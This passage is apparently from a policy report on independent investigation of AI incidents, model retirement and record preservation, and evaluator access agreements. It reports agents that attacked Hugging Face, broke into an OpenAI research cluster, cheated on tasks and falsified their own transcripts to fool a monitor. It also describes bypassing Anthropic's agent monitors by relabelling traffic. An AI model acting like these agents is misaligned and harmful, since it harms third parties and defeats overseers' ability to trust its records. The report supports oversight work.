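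To find out how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to an agent. With so small a sample, that 20% is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some it had missed, it put the true share at roughly 30%.

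On 3 August the investigators had proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI said it would take substantial extra time to assemble, and chose to go ahead with what they already had. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen, for a total of about 1,300. They could link 99 of 100 newly sampled messages to an agent in the collection, and concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

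The extra data changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had limited them to the original two days, the public report would have missed this.

Nobody could have read all of this material. If the average transcript contained two million tokens, the collection would amount to nearly two billion words, which would take one person about 65 working years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. They found it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Using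 another developer's model would have reduced this worry, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers could have avoided that problem.

### Questions that needed the model

The Decoder's account of METR's proposals lists what outsiders would need for a full investigation, which METR said could take weeks or months.

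| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, some with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| Ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how behaviour changes | Outside the agreed questions |

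The logs were enough to establish which models took part, what they did and how they divided the work. They are also good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so any given unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

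The logs are much weaker evidence about how an agent would behave in other conditions. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. But the agents were reading each other's messages, so they are closer to one observation of a group than to 533 separate tests, and the figure doesn't show how likely an agent working alone would be to attack a company. With access to the model, an investigator could give fresh copies the same tasks in a sealed environment, some with a message board and some without, and compare the results.

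The agents' motive is unclear. OpenAI calls attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues, drawing on many of the same records, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated program would score their work. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had mentioned the scoring program and 89 had mentioned solutions or other agents' transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents, and the investigators didn't have time to check its results carefully. If the investigators had been able to run the main model, they could have shown some copies exactly how the scoring worked and tested whether those copies lost interest in a mock-up of Hugging Face. A loss of interest would support the investigators' view that the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scoring.

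Experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol would have been only a partial substitute because the two models were trained differently. OpenAI's technical report says the company trained the main model while agents could already use an unintended message board and reach the internet. The model may have learned some of its behaviour then. Testing that idea would require the training records as well as the model. An ablation test would go further by training a new model without the suspect material. OpenAI could do this without unlocking the old model, but it would be expensive.

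OpenAI did investigate the training, and reports that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a run that contributed to the model. It says that training then rewarded the cheating, which "may have contributed" to what happened later. This account is fairly credible because OpenAI puts part of the blame on its own methods. But the outside investigators could not check it, or see whether OpenAI had overlooked another cause.

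Outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's proposed remedies either. OpenAI says a new test found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less common. It doesn't name the model it tested. If that wasn't the model that led the attack, the result may not apply to the one that did.

### Records the agents had changed

The investigators also couldn't trust every transcript. The agents wrongly believed that a program would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and they worked hard to mislead it. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the agent at some point appeared to do something different from what it really did. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial. They could have missed more skilful forgeries, but they would then have expected to find some of intermediate skill as well.

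Other gaps had more ordinary causes. The agents' virtual computers sometimes reset, which erased recent activity from the transcripts. The investigators estimate that these resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. They also had no exact times for most actions and had to estimate them.

The investigators' evidence includes nothing from an earlier message board. The agents' activity crashed the server in early July, and OpenAI says that switching to a new one erased the messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch. But according to the technical report, OpenAI took the old server offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage". Both statements can be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept a copy of the old one. If that copy includes the messages, someone could still study how the agents began to cooperate.

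OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and could perhaps have edited their messages. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely because they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed. They also found no sign that OpenAI had altered any transcripts, and OpenAI confirmed that it had given them unredacted copies.

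Such doubts make the locked model more valuable. An investigator who suspects that a transcript is false could rerun the task and see whether the model behaves similarly. The agents could not have tampered with the new run in advance, though it wouldn't prove what happened in July.

### Containment or removal of evidence

OpenAI had good reasons to lock the model away. Its agents had escaped a contained environment and then broken into OpenAI's own systems. Until the company had closed those routes, running the model for visitors could have caused a second incident. OpenAI says the restriction also applied to its own researchers. It announced the restriction before the investigators started work, so it can't have been reacting to their findings.

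Locking the model away also put the most important evidence out of reach, whatever OpenAI intended. The safety argument for this is strongest for the first few weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, yet it stayed on sale, and OpenAI gave the investigators a version without its cybersecurity filters to help them read the transcripts. The locked model may be riskier to run than Sol, although OpenAI describes the two as similar in scale, because it led nearly all of the attack and the investigators' report calls it "highly-persistent". But by 26 August OpenAI was slowly resuming some research under stricter controls, and a small supervised experiment with no outside connection would have been easier to defend than in July.

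Critics of the investigation argued that OpenAI was mainly protecting research secrets or hiding its own mistakes. They pointed out that it had withheld details of the model's training as intellectual property. Nobody has produced direct evidence for this motive. OpenAI could have had both commercial and safety reasons, and outsiders can't tell which applied just from the fact that the model was locked.

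OpenAI's conduct during the investigation counts against a general cover-up. It invited the investigators back twice, answered their questions and let them use ten times as much computing per minute on the last visit as on the first. A company that only wanted favourable publicity could have stopped after two days and 285 transcripts. OpenAI could still have wanted to keep outsiders away from one model.

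The critics' other complaints are better supported. Three people were too few for an incident of this size, and the agreement excluded the question many readers cared about most, why the agents behaved this way. Some argued that a report the company could redact shouldn't count as independent, or that the investigators should have publicly refused such terms. Refusing would have protected their reputation for independence, but the public would have had only OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues set out most of these limits themselves, so a careful reader can tell which conclusions their evidence supports. The bigger risk is that people who hear only that METR investigated will assume it examined the causes.

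Unlike deletion, encryption is reversible. Anyone who has the key to an encrypted model can restore it exactly as it was, so OpenAI could still let investigators run it next year. Losing the key would have the same effect as deleting the model, and any rerun would then depend on training a similar one from scratch. Even with the key, investigators would need the tasks, the settings and a replica of the environment as it was in July, before OpenAI strengthened it.

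On 1 September, Fortune (2026) still described the model as deactivated. OpenAI made new agreements with evaluators in November, but finding out how often this model would attack again will require access to the model itself.

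## Retired models and the records worth keeping

OpenAI withdrew its model in an emergency, but developers usually retire a model because a successor is ready and they need the computers to run it. In either case, outsiders can no longer run the old model, and what they can still learn about it depends on which records someone kept.

### How soon models disappear

In March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, an early model for writing computer code, that it would shut the model down in three days. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out that about 100 research papers had used Codex and that nobody outside OpenAI would be able to repeat the experiments. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex available to them through its research access programme.

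Developers now usually give more notice, but far more research depends on their models. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for articles published since January 2022. They used GPT-4o to identify from the abstracts which models researchers had used, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common. They found 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 papers. In 3,715 of those mentions (41.6%), the model had been retired before the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years of publication. All 3,715 were mentions of closed commercial models, and they made up 54% of the mentions of such models.

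The count is limited to abstracts, so it misses any version that researchers named only in the body of a paper. Two people checked 50 of GPT-4o's extractions and found them 96.2% accurate, with most of the errors being models it had missed. Wolfrath and colleagues give two different totals for the abstracts they searched, 61,077 and 65,955, although this doesn't affect the 41.6%. A model's retirement stops outsiders from rerunning a study on the same version, but it doesn't make the study's findings wrong.

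The share has also risen since the study. Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o as having no retirement date, but in October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down two dated versions on 14 January 2027. Counting all 1,318 mentions of GPT-4o would raise the share to 56%, though some of those papers are too old to fall within the two years. Wolfrath and colleagues used one of the two versions, through Microsoft's Azure service, to read the abstracts for their study. Azure may keep that version longer, but eventually nobody outside will be able to repeat their count exactly.

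In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) checked an earlier study in which Sarkar had asked models to outline the structure of written prompts and ranked eight of them by consistency. The measurements ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026. On 17 August, Sarkar sent a request to each of the fifteen models named in the study and found that ten were no longer available, including four of the eight ranked. The company hosting them had retired them in two batches, on 16 June and 15 July.

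Sarkar used a single host and had tried some of the models only briefly, so ten out of fifteen isn't an estimate for the whole industry. The models were also open-weight, so anyone with enough hardware could still run a published copy. But Sarkar couldn't verify which weights the host had been running, so a downloaded copy might behave differently from the model in the study.

Sarkar had saved 293 of the models' raw answers, which made it possible to redo the analysis and find several mistakes. For example, the main finding differed by 7 percentage points between two equally reasonable ways of merging the results. It remained unclear why a DeepSeek model had returned nothing in 27 attempts. Sarkar had originally concluded that the model was inaccessible. The more likely cause was Sarkar's program, which gave up after 60 seconds, but the model was retired before anyone could try again with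 a longer limit.

Longer notice gives people more time to save what they need, though many don't use it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined thousands of changes to public software on GitHub and estimated that 82% of switches away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. The figure was 89% for Anthropic's models, which were retired with 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service retired with a year's notice. The comparison is imperfect because leaving the OpenAI service meant rewriting a program instead of changing a model's name, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead. Still, evaluators who wait for a retirement notice before saving their records will probably do so too late.

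### What a later examiner would need

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files in March, the developer retires the model in June, and a court asks an expert to examine the incident in November. The expert would need several kinds of record.

| Record | What it should include | What it lets the expert do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every version in use, with the code needed to run it | Run the model again and ask it new questions |
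| Settings | Temperature, random seeds, length limits, numerical precision | Recreate the conditions of the original run |
| Prompts | The system prompt and the exact requests | Give the model the same instructions |
| Surrounding software | Filters, tools, permissions and the controlling program | Find out whether the model or something around it caused the fault |
| Logs | Requests, answers and actions, with times and model versions | Establish what happened and on whose instructions |
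| Test results | Every raw answer, failed run and score, with the grading method | Check earlier conclusions and find out what the developer knew |

No single record can replace the others. With only the logs, the expert could establish that the agent deleted the files but couldn't test whether a clearer instruction would have stopped it. That test requires the weights, but the weights alone would give the expert no record of what happened in March. To find out why the model had learned to delete files, the expert would also need the training records.

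A model's raw answers are the easiest records to keep, and outsiders can save them without the developer's help. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, gave 13 models the openings of 500 English and 676 Czech texts and asked them to continue. They archived the complete responses, the settings and, where the provider supplied them, word probabilities. They concentrated on closed models, since anyone can generate new text from an open-weight model later. They started too late for the original GPT-3 of 2020, which they describe as "probably lost forever". OpenAI may still have a copy, but outside linguists can study only the output that people saved.

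The records also need to refer to each other, or an examiner may not be able to tell which model produced which scores. *CARVE* (2026), a paper on using AI to lay out computer chips, describes a ledger that records this link. Each entry identifies the model, code version and random seeds, and lists the score on every test case and any failures. Someone with the ledger can recalculate the reported decisions.

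Even a correctly restored model may not behave exactly as it did before, because newer chips and software can slightly change its calculations. Before shutting a model down, the developer can save its word probabilities on a few hundred fixed prompts. An examiner would then run the same prompts on the restored model and compare the results. Tiny differences would be normal, but large ones would suggest that someone had loaded the wrong file or settings.

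### How a hash shows that a file is unchanged

An examiner who receives a file of weights in November needs to know that it is the same file as in March. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, can confirm this. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single weight would give a completely different one. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Its code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while its code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

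The developer calculates a hash of the weights file on the day of the test and gives it to the evaluator, who prints it in the report. Years later, whoever holds the file calculates the hash again, which would take about half an hour for two terabytes at a gigabyte per second. If the hashes match, the file is identical. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so publishing it doesn't help a thief or a competitor. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a small research project that keeps a SHA-256 record for every checkpoint it builds on. The software must identify the exact checkpoint before anyone trains it further.

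The evaluator has to receive the hash early, because a developer that holds the file and the only copy of the hash could replace both. A match can't show that the developer was running that file in March, or that the filters were the same. To cover the filters, settings and prompts, the developer can hash each of them, list the hashes in one document and hash that document. A damaged disk or a conversion to another file format also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

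Logs are harder because they grow every day. A developer can link them by including each day's hash in the next day's log before hashing that one. If someone later edits the log for 3 March, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An outsider who has only the hash for 31 March could detect the change. But the chain can't show whether a log was complete or accurate when it was hashed, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their own transcripts.

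### Who should hold the records

Leaving storage to developers is cheap and creates no extra copies that could be stolen, because they already have the weights and know how to run them. But a developer could delete a model after an unwelcome finding, or go bankrupt and leave nobody in charge of the archive. Outsiders would also still need the developer's permission to examine anything.

An independent custodian could hold a copy of a retired model in escrow, releasing it only under conditions agreed in advance. Businesses already do this with ordinary software, so that a customer can get the source code if the supplier fails. A custodian of AI models might give an investigator access after a serious incident or a court order. The term "evidentiary model escrow" for this idea appears in the title of a work cited by *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026). The biggest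 weakness of escrow is security, because a custodian holding the retired models of five companies would be an attractive target and would need protection as good as the companies' own.

A public archive would be best for repeating research because nobody would need permission to use it, but nobody can take back a published model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence forbade it. For more dangerous models, it suggests limiting downloads to vetted researchers, or letting people use a model in a closed environment without access to the weights. Two biomedical collections, dbGaP and UK Biobank, already control access to sensitive genetic and health data. Public release makes most sense for models that are no more capable than ones people can already download.

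The developer and the custodian can also share control. Each would store an encrypted copy of the weights, and they would split the key among three holders so that any two could open the file but no one could do it alone. For example, if the key is 12, they could use a line that starts at a height of 12 and rises by 5 with each step. Its heights at steps one, two and three are 17, 22 and 27, and each holder gets one of these points. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

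If the developer, the custodian and a regulator each held one share of the decryption key, and any two shares could unlock the model, the developer couldn't block an investigation that the other two supported. If a thief had a 2% chance of stealing each share in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of getting at least two would be about 0.12%. Splitting the key protects the model only in storage. An examiner has to decrypt the model to run it, and so needs the same kind of secure room used for testing a new model.

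### What developers have promised

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released, and of every model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers still have a lot to learn from old ones. Some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hoped that gentler retirement would reduce this risk. The most speculative reason was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

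Anthropic's promise makes later examination possible but doesn't give outsiders a right to it. The company said it had to withdraw its other models from public use because the cost and complexity of running models grow roughly in proportion to their number. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep the transcript, but it made no similar promise about system prompts, filters or usage logs. It didn't define "significant internal use", so the promise might not cover an experimental model that only a few engineers had run. Because the promise lasts as long as the company, it would end if Anthropic went bankrupt, which is when an independent copy would be most useful.

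When Anthropic retires a model, the weights stay inside the company and the public loses access, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic acknowledges that this stops researchers from continuing or comparing studies, and says it hopes to make past models available again at some point. The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers, and to API users who ask. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* encourages anyone with a use for the model to apply, but doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping other retired models available. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to retire on 22 January 2027, 60 days after Anthropic announced the retirement. Britain's AI Security Institute tested that model before its release, and once it retires, anyone who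 wants to check the findings will need Anthropic's help.

Other developers seem to have promised less. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, and asked for a practical way to keep using old models. Kim compared the retirement policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and mentions only Anthropic as having committed to keep weights. OpenAI doesn't mention keeping weights, though it says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act faster. But it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and the two dated versions of GPT-4o, and its retirement schedule doesn't explain why.

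OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it in the API. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese-language account of users' campaign to save the model, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI in July to publish the weights, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by 11 October.

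Most of the campaigners miss talking to GPT-4o, but there is also a legal reason to keep it. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. An expert witness might want to run the version a particular person had used. American courts generally expect companies to preserve evidence relevant to a lawsuit, so OpenAI may well be keeping those versions, though it has not publicly promised to.

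Starlight (2026) objects to retirement for a different reason in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, arguing that many older Claude models are strongly averse to it and that retiring them is disrespectful. The evidence is what the models write when asked about retirement, which is a weak guide to whether they have experiences. If the argument were right, storing the weights might not be enough, because the models would still be out of use.

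### Privacy and the order to keep ChatGPT conversations

Logs can contain medical questions, business plans and confessions that the people who typed them may want deleted. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright, and they argued that deleted chats might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, but the order made it keep chats that users believed they had erased, except those of some business customers.

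OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but a district judge let it stand. The general duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI still had to keep what it had already stored and new conversations from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. In November the magistrate judge told OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

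A rule for AI incidents could copy the later, narrower stages of the case. A developer could keep all its logs briefly, then delete everything except a random sample and any records connected to a known incident. The sample would help estimate how common something is. But a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including any particular conversation, so the developer would also have to stop deleting related logs as soon as someone reported harm. Removing names from the logs offers only limited protection for users, because people often describe themselves in their messages.

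Customers may refuse even short retention. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on some of its models for 30 days to help detect misuse and complex cyberattacks. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, relaying a CNBC report, says many business customers raised concerns. In September, Anthropic announced a replacement that lets businesses control how their data is stored and reviewed, with automated safety monitoring that doesn't require Anthropic's staff to read anything. The replacement is better for privacy, but an investigator may now have to ask dozens of companies for records that Anthropic alone would have held.

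Privacy is a much weaker reason to delete safety test logs. Evaluators usually write the questions themselves, so these logs rarely contain anything about customers. A developer could keep them for decades with little risk to anyone's privacy.

### Theft, cost and dangerous models

A thief could steal any stored model, but a retired model is easier to protect than one in service. Nobody needs daily access to it, so the developer can encrypt it and keep it on a machine with no network connection. Its value to a thief also falls with time. Open-weight models have recently matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models within four to seven months, and Claude Opus 4.5 will be about fourteen months old when it retires. A thief who stole it then might gain little that wasn't already free to download. This doesn't apply to models withdrawn early because they are unusually dangerous.

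Storing the weights is cheap. Anthropic calls its promise "a small and low-cost first step". At the storage price used earlier, two terabytes would cost about $550 a year. Logs take up more space. A service that handles a billion requests a day, at eight kilobytes each, produces eight terabytes daily, and keeping six months of logs would cost about $33,000 a month at the same price. A large developer could afford that easily, but a small company that builds products on someone else's model might struggle with its own share, and with the staff time needed to keep old software working.

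The hardest objection is that some models may be too dangerous to keep. Health authorities have argued for decades about a similar question, whether to keep the smallpox virus. The disease no longer exists in nature, but two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the virus. Those who want to keep it say it helps research into vaccines and treatments. Those who want it destroyed can point to 1978, when the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a woman who worked upstairs. The World Health Organization's members have repeatedly put off setting a date for destroying the virus.

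A stored model does nothing until someone runs it, so unlike a virus, it can't escape by accident. Deleting it brings less safety than it seems to, because a developer that still has the training data and methods could build something similar. Faulty models are also often the most worth studying. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised almost anything users said, including plainly dangerous decisions, and withdrew it within days, as 量子位 recounts. Anyone investigating what went wrong would need that version, because its replacement behaved differently.

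The law sometimes requires a developer to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. Keeping the weights would have let the company continue to benefit from what it had taken. Where deletion is justified, the developer can still keep the model's hash, the test results and a signed account of who ordered the deletion and why. An outside evaluator could also run a last set of tests before the deletion, if the order allows it.

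### How long the law requires records to last

The most detailed record-keeping rules in the European Union's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The systems must also record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

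Most chatbots are not high-risk systems in this sense. The act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind them, and developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter agree to keep documentation of each model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. These records would help an examiner find out what a developer knew, but the code doesn't require the developer to keep the weights, so nobody might be able to run the model.

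New York came close to requiring more useful records. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on the most capable AI models. That version required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The governor signed the act in December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and amendments in March 2026 replaced much of the text with wording modelled on a Californian law. Under the new wording, a developer can leave sensitive details out of the safety documents it publishes but must keep the full versions for five years. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to no longer require developers to keep repeatable test records.

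The European retention periods don't match the pace of a typical dispute. Suppose a high-risk hiring system rejects an applicant in January, and she learns in September that it may have treated women unfairly. The documentation will exist for years, but unless another law or an earlier complaint had required the company to keep the log of her application, the company could have deleted that log in July.

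## Whether voluntary terms are enough or access must be required by law

A developer that keeps all its records can still refuse to show them to anyone. Most of what outsiders know about the inside of AI companies comes from agreements the companies could have declined. Those agreements became much more generous during 2026, while some legislators began to make outside checks compulsory. This section compares the agreements with the laws and asks whether a developer could still withdraw a system from outside testing under each.

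### The first evaluators inside a company

In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's agent monitors. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. The researcher found flaws that an evaluator using an API could hardly have discovered. For example, the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic, which then bypassed the monitors entirely.

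The terms of the visit favoured Anthropic. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received the researcher's 26-page report, while only some of METR's own staff got a copy, with parts redacted. The public did not see the more detailed findings until May. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but Charnock and colleagues found no sign of an agreed procedure in case the company refused to fix a flaw.

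METR negotiated better terms for the wider study that contained those findings, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The four companies it examined, including OpenAI, let METR publish without their approval. But a few weeks later, in June, METR (2026) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The terms differed because METR and OpenAI negotiated each project separately.

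Voluntary terms have also allowed blunt criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

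Anthropic didn't punish METR for this. Five months later it gave METR much deeper access, and METR published reviews of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. This is some of the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep its access. But it involves only one evaluator and one company, and METR's criticism of an argument in a document didn't delay a product launch, which would have been a harder test of Anthropic's tolerance.

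### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. He promised them desks, company laptops and ongoing access, with permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to thezvi, Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

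Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control by the developer, and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But two unnamed people told Reuters that in private negotiations, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and stopping evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time.

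That second restriction would be harmful in such a small field. An evaluator has to see the monitoring at more than one company to tell which company's is worse.

Anthropic replied that the claim didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

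Much of the Reuters account still holds after these replies. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI confirmed that it redacts. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a clause, an evaluator's freedom to publish depends on who decides what is confidential. The details that matter most to a risk assessment may also be the ones a company most wants to protect. For example, if a training method taught a model to cheat, a report that omitted the method would not explain why the model cheated.

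Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Evaluators have tried to improve their bargaining position by agreeing on minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. If every credible evaluator refused worse terms, a developer couldn't simply hire the most accommodating one, but the signatories can't stop a new firm from accepting less.

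### What Anthropic agreed with METR

By 8 October Anthropic had become more open in at least some of its talks, and a week later it published its terms. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Reuters, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow limits, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

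METR is the only evaluator on these terms so far. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly object |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

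SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio better terms afterwards. A trial period is reasonable for a firm the company doesn't know. But during that period the evaluator has a strong reason to avoid offending the company, which also decides when the trial has gone well enough.

Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. But UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, describes the same categories as grounds for redaction. The difference matters for architecture because METR can warn that a design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor without describing the design, but it may never learn of the problem if it can't see the design.

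Some security specialists doubt that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says they will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. He points out that Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work in much bigger teams. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as a rare case of voluntary oversight. Both can be right, since six people may find serious faults even if they can't vouch for the whole company.

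Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The day before, METR had asked developers for private interviews with staff, which would better protect someone with a complaint. The reported terms also include no notice period or limit on Anthropic's right to end the arrangement. Anthropic has given up its veto over publication, but METR may still need Anthropic's goodwill to stay in the building. The publicity gives METR some protection, because people now know it is there and would ask why if it left.

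### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised "deep access", including model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. The access would depend on what each evaluation needed, so the terms vary considerably.

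| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; the two sides have yet to agree the scope of a broader test of monitoring |
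| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's agreement is the most fully described. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert oversight, that demanding tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

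The rules for information from staff are much tighter. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a manager dropped a safety test because the model kept failing it, and there is no written record of why. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule keeps gossip out of a public report, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

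Critics say these terms fall well short of the access that Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees. None could read Slack, the staff messaging system. According to NPR, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That employee therefore couldn't discuss a concern with Apollo in detail without the company's knowledge.

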